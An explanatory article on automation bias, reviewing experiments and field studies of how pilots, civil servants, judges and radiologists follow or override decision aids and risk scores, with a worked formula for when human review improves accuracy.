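# Automation bias and human judgement in planning, medicine and welfare decisions

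## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice, or to assume all is well because it gives no warning, when other available evidence shows the computer is wrong. Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits, where pilots work with software that monitors the instruments and recommends actions. Planning departments, hospitals and welfare offices now also use decision aids, software that scores, recommends, flags, summarises or drafts while a person formally decides. These aids score benefit claims, mark suspicious areas on scans and draft recommendations on building applications.

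The person is there partly to catch the software's mistakes. Experiments can measure how often people do so, but the results depend a good deal on what the experimenter counts.

### The basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The bias produces two kinds of error.

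A commission error is acting on wrong advice from an automated aid. For example, a benefits officer might send a repayment demand because software flagged a tenant as overpaid, even though the payslips in the file show that the tenant declared all their income. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. A planning officer might approve an extension that will destroy a protected tree because the checking software raised no alert, even though the tree is plainly marked on the site plan.

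Complacency means becoming less watchful. Researchers usually measure it by comparing how many malfunctions people detect when automation does the work with how many they detect when they do the work by hand. If a clerk stops reading a sample of the parking permits that a system approves because the system has worked well for a year, the clerk has become complacent, even if no bad permit has yet gone through.

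The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting an aid's advice when following it would have given a better decision. For example, a welfare adviser who once saw the software misjudge a client might ignore its correct warning that another client is about to lose a payment. Aversion can do as much harm as deference. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. Some people also show selective adherence, following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or a prior belief.

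Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point out in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that a mistake made with a computer's help is automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. They count evidence as available if someone with the right expertise could recognise it as contradictory by making a proper effort. If the payslips are in another department's database, or the officer has an impossible number of files to clear that day, the tenant gets the same wrong letter, but the fault lies in the design of the job.

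### The 1999 flight-task experiment

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing the same simulated flight task with and without a decision aid. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

The participants were 80 undergraduates earning course credit, not pilots. Each sat alone at a computer with a four-part screen and used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile, they had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft symbol passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events across eight trials of just over eight minutes each.

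Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events, and on six other occasions it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka puts its reliability at 94% for announcing events, 94% for its instructions and 88% overall. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate.

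| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | could not arise |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aid must account for the difference, because students who had it stopped watching the gauges closely enough to catch the events without its help. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group 65% accuracy on these events, but her average of 2.44 misses out of six works out to 59%.) Commission errors, in which students followed a wrong directive from the aid, were even more common. Only one student resisted all six wrong directives, and 23% followed all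 of them.

According to the abstract of the 1999 article, people without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true for the events the aid missed, but over all 100 events the aided students gave about five more correct responses. In Skitka's averages, they gave roughly eleven more than the unaided students when the aid was right, a little over two fewer when it gave no alert, and almost four fewer when its directive was wrong.

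The 65% and 41% figures come from undergraduates doing a task that imitates flying, with no passengers or career at stake. They are easily confused with results from pilots, because the same researchers also tested professionals. A trade-press article, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), distinguishes the two groups. In separate trials, pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false engine-fire message. Virtually all of them shut down the engine, although they later wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In another study, which Jovchevski and colleagues date to 1992, 75% of crews with an automated checklist shut down an engine on faulty advice, compared with 25% of crews with a traditional one.

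### Why people follow a wrong aid

Skitka and her co-authors favoured the explanation that people are saving effort. Checking takes work, and an aid that is usually right gives people a good excuse to skip it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised commission errors by 65.8% compared with having no aid, and one reason was that the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work.

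The review evidence that Jovchevski and colleagues summarise shows automation bias even in people doing a single task, including clinicians looking for cancer on scans or reading heart traces. Older accounts treated it mainly as a problem of doing several things at once. Divided attention may have contributed to it in the flight task, where participants had to use the joystick continuously, and a heavy workload probably makes checking worse.

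Some people believe that the machine is better than they are. In a trust game that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, players first judged whether another player would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% still cooperated with no advice, and 44% did so with advice, labelled as coming from an AI, that encouraged cooperation. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect.

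The students in the flight task guessed, on average, that the aid was about 82% reliable, below its true 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong directives. Overestimating the aid's reliability therefore cannot fully explain why they followed them. However, students who believed more strongly that the aid made them more accurate did tend to follow more wrong directives (a correlation of 0.59).

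Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person saves effort by not looking at evidence that contradicts the aid, while in the strong form, the person looks at that evidence but trusts the aid anyway. Their main example is a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI figure that contradicted their own assessment. The change improved the estimate 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times. Saving effort explains little here, since the experts had already made their own assessments.

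A sceptic could object that deferring is rational for someone who is unsure, and that the study did not control for confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that whether trust is well placed depends on what the system can do, however confident its user feels. That is a fair point about the word "trust", but it gives little help to the pathologist, who cannot tell at the time whether this is one of the 29 or one of the 38.

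The last main explanation is diffused responsibility. People tend to try less hard in a group than alone, and Skitka suggested to Aviation Today that they treat a computer as another member of the team. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66, the strongest in the experiment). But they answered that question after the session, so some may have been rationalising their behaviour afterwards.

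In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether another human would help by having 144 students do the task alone or in pairs. The pairs missed as many events and followed as many wrong directives as the students working alone, so requiring a second signature on a file may not reduce errors. Telling students that they must verify each directive made no significant difference, and neither did a "Verify" prompt on the screen. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut the average number of wrong directives followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not reduce missed events.

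These explanations can all be true at once, each contributing to a different degree. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

### Discretion, and the move from the counter to the screen

Unlike a student in a simulator, an official needs permission to act against a computer's advice. Discretion is the freedom the law gives an official to weigh the facts of a case and make exceptions. An official who has none cannot usefully disagree with the computer.

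Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how officials' room for judgement shrank in large public agencies. They start from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea of street-level bureaucrats, such as welfare workers, tax inspectors and police officers, who meet citizens in person and have substantial freedom in handing out benefits or penalties. Lipsky argued that these officials in effect make policy, because their routines and decisions are what the public actually receives.

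Officials who handled Dutch student grants were free to use their own judgement. They knew many of their applicants and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They decided that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education.

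The grants office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print the officials' decisions. As computers took over more functions and the number of applicants grew, the agency had to make its assessments more formal. Bovens and Zouridis call the next stage a screen-level bureaucracy. Officials still handle cases, but through fixed electronic forms and decision trees, and many of the choices are already built into the software. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software handles nearly all decisions, and the influential people are the system analysts and designers.

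Automation bias occurs mainly in the screen-level office, where a person still makes the decision and can wrongly agree with the system. Once the system decides by itself, no caseworker can defer to it, and a mistaken rule affects everyone it covers until somebody appeals or a designer notices. An office can also drift between the two. If caseworkers rarely depart from the system's advice, or lose the ability to judge a case without it (deskilling), they may keep signing decisions long after they have stopped judging the cases themselves.

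A literature review, *Digital Discretion*, concludes that moving discretion into software can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones. When software applies the rules, whether someone came by car does not affect the decision, but nobody telephones to ask what went wrong.

### The arithmetic of human review

An override is a decision that departs from the aid's recommendation. Whether overrides help depends on which recommendations people reject, and the calculation is simple for a yes/no decision.

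Let *a* be the share of cases in which the aid is right. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of its wrong recommendations that the person overrides. The harmful override rate, *h*, is the share of its right recommendations that the person overrides. When there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer, so the person and the aid together are correct whenever the person accepts a right recommendation or overrides a wrong one.

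Joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The aid alone would score *a*. Review adds (1 − *a*)*c* and takes away *ah*, so it improves on the aid only if

*c*/*h* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side rises quickly as the aid becomes more accurate, because reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to override by mistake. With an aid that is right 70% of the time, reviewers improve on the aid's accuracy if their correction rate is more than 2.3 times their harmful override rate. At 90% accuracy the multiple is 9, and at 99% it is 99.

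If an aid is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and reviewers wrongly override 5% of its correct recommendations, they introduce 45 errors. They must then correct 45 of the aid's 100 wrong recommendations just to match the accuracy of the aid alone.

| | Reviewers catch 30% of errors | Reviewers catch 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 30 | 60 |
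| Joint accuracy | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| Agreement rate | 92.5% | 89.5% |

The agreement rate is the share of all cases in which the person follows the aid, whether the aid is right or wrong. Doubling the correction rate here makes review useful instead of harmful, but changes the agreement rate by only three percentage points.

The same calculation applies to the flight task if we count every failure to respond correctly as a departure from the aid. The aid was right on 88 of every 100 events. The students got 5.6% of those wrong and 47% of the other 12 right. The ratio of the second percentage to the first is 8.3, above the threshold of 7.3, so the students did better than the aid, but by less than one event in 100.

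The formula gives every mistake the same weight, although wrongly stopping a family's income is usually worse than paying for a week too long. It also assumes that the correction rate stays the same when the aid improves. The review evidence that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests otherwise, because people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

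Published error rates need the same care, because they depend on which trials are counted. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and 702 young members of the public with some university education to identify aircraft, then gave them AI advice and let them change their answers. The researchers sorted the results by whether the advice was right and whether the person switched to it. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of all trials, and the cadets in 3.9%. But those trials included ones with right advice, in which automation bias could not occur. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model estimated rates of 18.2% and 8.3%. The researchers counted about 45% of trials in both groups as algorithm aversion, but they treat that figure cautiously because a person who does not switch may just be confident in the first answer.

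Researchers can calculate these rates because they know the right answers and plant the wrong advice. A public agency often has only its agreement rate, which cannot by itself show whether officials have automation bias. Suppose officials follow a 90%-accurate aid in 92.5% of 1,000 cases, and so override it 75 times. Joint accuracy is 97.5% if all 75 overrides catch errors, but 82.5% if they all spoil correct recommendations. The agreement rate also doesn't show why officials agreed. They may have checked the file and found the aid right, or had no contrary evidence to find. They may also have been protecting themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues describe doctors who risk being marked as overprescribers if they depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, an American prescription-monitoring system.

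## Experiments with civil servants and judges

Unlike the students in the flight task, officials and judges make decisions that affect people's jobs or liberty. Researchers have studied how they respond to a decision aid, using an invented personnel file for the officials and real court cases for the judges. Both groups rejected the advice far more often than the flight task would suggest.

### The teacher with the low score

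Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, report three experiments in the Netherlands. Each participant played a member of a secondary school's board and had to choose which of three teachers' contracts to end after a trial year, because the school could keep only two. The first two experiments used ordinary citizens, since volunteers from the local community sit on real Dutch school boards. The third used civil servants from ministries, local government, water boards, defence and the police.

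Participants saw a table with a short written evaluation of each of three teachers by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well each teacher would perform. The evaluation was positive for one teacher, mixed for another and negative for the third. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores had proved 95% accurate.

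The researchers made sure the score and the written evaluation conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, always had the mixed or the positive evaluation. Anyone who ended her contract was following the score against the written evidence.

| Share who ended the contract of the lowest-scoring teacher | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
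| Experiment 2: 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Experiment 3: 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

About 80% of the citizens ended the contract of the teacher with the worst written evaluation, whether an algorithm or experts had produced the scores. The small differences between the algorithm and the experts in the first two experiments could easily be due to chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the experts.

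Alon-Barkat and Busuioc hypothesised that people would follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert when the same evidence contradicted both. People did not do so in any of the experiments, so the researchers report no automation bias. They chose this comparison because earlier studies of risk scores had compared advice with no advice, and that design cannot separate the effect of an algorithm from the effect of any professional-looking number.

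### Advice that fits a stereotype

The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence. The lowest-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname for half the participants, while for the other half she was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who are often negatively stereotyped. The researchers analysed only participants of Dutch descent, which left 792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants.

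| Share who ended the contract of the lowest-scoring teacher | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, experts' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, experts' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both kinds of score, 12.3% of citizens (about 47 people) ended the contract of the teacher with the Moroccan surname, and 8.6% (about 35) ended that of the teacher with the Dutch surname. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level in a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction (p = 0.042), but not in a two-sided test (p = 0.083). The researchers had registered their prediction in advance, which justifies the one-sided test, but the evidence is still fairly weak. When they kept only the participants who had read the task properly, the rates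 were 9.5% and 7%, and the smaller difference was no longer significant.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence affects human and algorithmic advice alike, because the gap did not differ significantly between the two. But nearly all of the gap came from participants who thought human experts had produced the score. It was only one percentage point among those who thought an algorithm had produced it. The experiment therefore offers some evidence that citizens use advice selectively, but very little that they do so when the advice comes from an algorithm.

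The civil servants did the reverse, ending the contract of the teacher with the Moroccan surname less often than that of the teacher with the Dutch surname (5.0% against 8.3%). They answered the survey in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to select families for fraud checks.

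The authors think the scandal most likely explains the difference. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the experts, which was not a significant difference. This fits the idea that news of the scandal had made the others distrustful. But it is not strong proof, because people who follow such news may differ in other ways, and the smaller group would have shown a significant difference only if the effect was large.

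Distrust of algorithms also cannot explain why the civil servants favoured the teacher with the Moroccan surname, because they did so even when the score came from human experts. The scandal may have made them more alert to ethnic discrimination in general, or they may have wanted to look unprejudiced, particularly as the invitation came from a survey panel linked to the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge the second explanation but prefer the first.

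Professional training may also explain the difference. The authors doubt it, because other studies have found discrimination among highly educated professionals. But Kahn and colleagues tested the narrower question of wrong advice, and found that West Point cadets followed it less than half as often as young members of the public. The civil servants were also older than the citizens (55 on average, against 47), and more of them had higher education. Since nobody gave civil servants the same task before the scandal, the experiments cannot show how much of the difference the scandal caused.

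### What the teacher task could detect

Participants had a single decision to make and saw both pieces of information in one small table, so they did not have to search for the evidence against the score. In the flight task, students missed events because they had stopped looking at the gauges. The teacher task could detect people who saw the contrary evidence and trusted the algorithm anyway, but not people who would never have opened the file, as might well happen when an official has many cases and a close deadline.

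Participants also could not become complacent, because they used the scores only once. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest this may be why their results differ from those in aviation and healthcare, where people work every day with automation that is usually right. They expect that officials might defer more after long experience with a system that performs well.

The comparison also could not detect whether participants deferred too much to algorithms and consultants equally, because the groups would then show no difference. A third group that saw only the written evaluations would have shown how much any score influenced people. The results do limit how common such deference could have been, since only about one citizen in nine followed the score.

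The experiments show that most participants gave more weight to a written evaluation than to a number, but it is harder to say whether overriding the score was wise. The teachers are fictional, so there is no right answer, and participants had read that the scores were 95% accurate. Anyone who believed that had a good reason to follow the score over a few lines from a personnel officer. If the claim were true, many of the overrides would be examples of algorithm aversion.

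### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

Court studies can compare decisions made with and without advice, and those decisions have real consequences. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that they believe was the first randomised test of a risk score on real judicial decisions.

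After an arrest, a judge in Dane County decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns these scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

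Court staff calculated the assessment for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence as cases arrived, so prosecutors could not influence which group a person was in. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or record.

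*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The percentages below are calculated from its published counts.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge required cash bail when the formula recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
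| Judge required cash bail when the formula recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Agreement rate | 69.9% | 75.5% |

An agreement rate of 75.5% might look like heavy reliance on the formula. But the judge's decisions matched its recommendations 69.9% of the time without seeing them, so the recommendations account for only about 5.6 percentage points. They changed who had to pay cash bail, while the overall share who had to pay it stayed almost the same. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and AI, give 70% as the agreement rate for judges who saw the assessment, but in the trial's own counts that is the rate without it.)

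Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked whether the decisions improved. They counted cash bail as a mistake if the person would have behaved well on a signature bond, and a signature bond as a mistake if the person missed court or committed a crime. But nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

Despite this, the two groups can be compared because people were randomly assigned to them. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If fewer of these people received a signature bond in the first group than in the second, correspondingly more people in the first group must have been given cash bail unnecessarily. The researchers can therefore estimate the difference in error rates without knowing either rate.

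The researchers found no significant difference for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Because the judge had only two possible decisions, accuracy would have risen by 5.6 points if the extra 5.6 points of agreement had all been with right recommendations. The lack of a detectable improvement suggests that the judge also followed some wrong ones. Whether that was automation bias depends on what else the judge knew in those cases, and the researchers did not have access to all of that information.

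The judge still overrode about a quarter of the recommendations, usually to be more lenient. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, following the formula every time would have produced more unnecessary cash bail. They also gave the same inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge, and less accurate. The judge never saw Llama 3's answers, so the test cannot show how judges would respond to its advice.

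These results come from interim data in one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them mainly as an illustration of their method. The same judge handled cases with and without the assessment, so what the judge learned from cases with it could have affected decisions in cases without it.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia began using a risk score across the state in 2002 to keep some people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how judges used it. The score predicted whether a person would be convicted of another felony within three years. If the score fell below a cutoff, a ticked box on the front of the sentencing papers recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation or a shorter jail term.

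People who score just below a cutoff are very similar to those who score just above it, so a sudden change in sentences at the cutoff shows the effect of the recommendation. People just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, although they followed it for fewer than half of the people who received it.

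Judges in Virginia could easily ignore the ticked box. They had to give written reasons for a sentence outside the official guidelines, but the box only widened the range that the guidelines allowed. A judge who imposed the usual prison sentence was still within the guidelines and needed no written reasons.

In many overrides, judges were more lenient toward young defendants than the score recommended. Young people tend to get high risk scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Using the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points.

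These overrides should not all be counted as errors. The score measured the risk of another conviction, while a sentence also reflects how much blame a person deserves. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to offend again and still have a good reason not to send him to prison. Correction and harmful override rates make sense only when the aid measures the same thing the person is judging.

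Other overrides are harder to defend. Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in racial disparities across the state as a whole, but found one in the courts that responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a similar pattern in a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges more often accepted low scores for white defendants and overrode similar scores for black defendants. This is better evidence of selective adherence to an algorithm than the Dutch surname test, although defendants with equal scores may differ in ways that researchers cannot see.

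Judges may also follow a score to protect themselves from blame. Virginia used a separate tool for people convicted of sex offences, which could only authorise longer sentences than the guidelines otherwise allowed. Average sentences for this group nevertheless fell after the tool was introduced. In interviews, judges told Stevenson and Doleac that the consequences for a judge are worse after releasing someone who reoffends than after locking up someone who would not have. The researchers hypothesise that a low score may give a judge some political cover for leniency.

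In their published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the risk assessment did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. The earlier paper also found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. In Kentucky, an initial rise in releases almost disappeared within a few years.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc feared the opposite, that deference would grow, but they had in mind repeated use of a system that performs well. In Virginia, even the best predictions Stevenson and Doleac could build explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Judges might still come to rely on a system that predicted better.

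### Which overrides help

Judges differ widely in how often they follow the same kind of advice. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that, when the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from the recommendation often gave criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more weight than the tool did.

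Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who cover research published up to 2025, conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most and that judges show no sign of relying on them too much. They think this should calm fears of automation bias in the courts. Judges override the scores too often to be obeying them automatically, but automation bias is still possible in particular cases, because a judge could reject many good recommendations and still accept the bad ones. The evidence also comes overwhelmingly from the United States, covers only a few tools, and includes just one randomised field trial, the one in Dane County.

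The most useful evidence in their review on the quality of overrides comes from Angelova and colleagues, who studied 62 judges making bail decisions. Some judges made better decisions than they would have by following the algorithm's recommendations. To see what those judges might have noticed, Angelova and colleagues collected extra details from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant was homeless.

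The more and less successful judges both used information beyond the algorithm's recommendation, but only the more successful ones chose details that helped. They were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

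## Breast screening with a wrong computer suggestion

Doctors eventually learn whether most breast-screening decisions were right, which is harder to establish for bail decisions. A biopsy, a test on a small sample of tissue, can confirm a cancer, and cancers that screening missed are often diagnosed within a few years.

The findings appear to conflict, because radiologists follow many of the wrong computer suggestions that researchers plant, yet whole screening programmes that use the software find more cancers than those that do not.

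### How radiologists read a mammogram

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe the German screening programme in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Staff take two images of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either radiologist finds something suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If they still suspect cancer, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound. For every 1,000 women in the study, clinics recalled about 42, recommended a biopsy for ten and found cancer in six.

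Radiologists can record their judgement on a scale called BI-RADS. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee radiologists, treats grades 1 and 2 as benign, 3 as uncertain, and 4 and 5 as malignant. The grade helps determine whether a woman gets reassurance, closer follow-up or a biopsy.

Software can mark suspicious areas on the images or suggest a grade. It can also score each scan for risk, so that two radiologists read the riskiest scans and only one reads the rest. In some designs it replaces one of the two radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues cite a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist working with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

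American clinics widely adopted an older generation of marking software, called computer-aided detection, and could claim payment for using it, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the expected benefit. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, partly blames how radiologists read images alongside the software. Imaging Technology News (2023) reports that several studies found the software could make radiologists' performance worse.

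One danger is an omission error. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist in a busy session who sees no marks on a scan, quickly signs it off as negative and misses a small tumour.

### Twelve wrong grades out of forty

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for commission errors. The radiologists graded 50 mammograms, each after seeing a suggested grade that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

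Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size and experience of each group.

| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

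When the suggestion was right, the three groups did about equally well. They still got nearly a fifth of the grades wrong, so they did not always copy the software. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones but still got over half the grades wrong.

The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 test scans, or 70%. By the joint-accuracy formula, the inexperienced radiologists would have been correct on about 62% of those scans, worse than if they had accepted every suggestion, and the very experienced ones on about 71%. The table slightly understates how often radiologists rejected a wrong suggestion, because a radiologist can reject one wrong grade and choose another wrong one.

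Inexperienced radiologists were particularly likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. Too high a grade can lead to an unnecessary biopsy, while too low a grade can delay cancer treatment. The inexperienced group rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own grading skill at two. Their low confidence may have made them easier to mislead.

Dratsch and colleagues did not have the radiologists grade the same scans without suggestions. Some of the 12 scans may have been difficult anyway, so we cannot tell from the table how many mistakes the wrong suggestions caused. Difficulty alone seems unlikely to explain a fall from about 80% to 20%, but the suggestions' effect could be smaller than that gap.

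The order of the errors probably mattered too. Ten correct suggestions in a row gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system before its first mistake. If the mistakes had come first, the radiologists might have checked later suggestions more carefully.

The experiment greatly exaggerates the total harm to expect in a real clinic, because its suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than those of software in clinical use. But it may understate how readily radiologists in a clinic would follow any single wrong suggestion. A radiologist who sees 12 mistakes in one session may be more likely to become suspicious than one who has seen thousands of good suggestions.

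In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that the radiologists' answers had no consequences for patients. He concludes that the experiment shows radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in routine screening. He also cites another experiment, in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. As with the Dutch teacher scores, the problem may lie partly in how people use advice from any source.

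### When the software leaves a cancer unmarked

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied what happens when AI software misses a cancer. Ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme in Britain, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. Cameras tracked their eyes both times.

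The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the software got wrong. It had left the cancer unmarked in 14 cases and marked something harmless in another 14. For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six.

False marks did much less damage. Readers correctly cleared 21% of the normal scans that the software had falsely marked when they read them without AI, and 39% when they read them with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal scan on which the software placed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly recommended recall for that scan without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

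The readers called fewer scans suspicious in both sets of cases, so they may simply have become more reluctant to recall women in the second round. This is hard to rule out because all of them used AI second. They also moved their eyes less often on the missed cancers, making 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. That fits with a less careful search, but a change of about 6% seems too small to explain the whole drop in sensitivity.

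Taib and colleagues suggest adjusting the software so that it misses fewer cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false marks. But readers take longer when there are more marks. According to AuntMinnie, they spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more.

### Who is most easily misled

Experience seems to help more against false alarms than against missed cancers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans, found the same pattern for false alarms as Dratsch and colleagues did. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI. When the AI flagged something harmless, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. It fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63%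 among very experienced ones. These figures rest on only 30 ratings per group, but the differences between the groups are large.

The NHS readers missed many unmarked cancers despite their long experience. An experienced reader can recognise harmless tissue under a false mark, but that skill does not help with an unmarked cancer the reader never looks at. To find it, the reader must search the whole image as carefully as they would without AI. The readers had limited experience of using AI, so the study cannot show whether they would learn to compensate or come to rely on it more.

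Narrowing the search can also be useful. In another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, reports that the 12 radiologists became about 4% better on a measure of how well they separated cancers from normal scans, without taking longer. Their sensitivity and specificity did not change, though. (Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom a reader correctly clears.)

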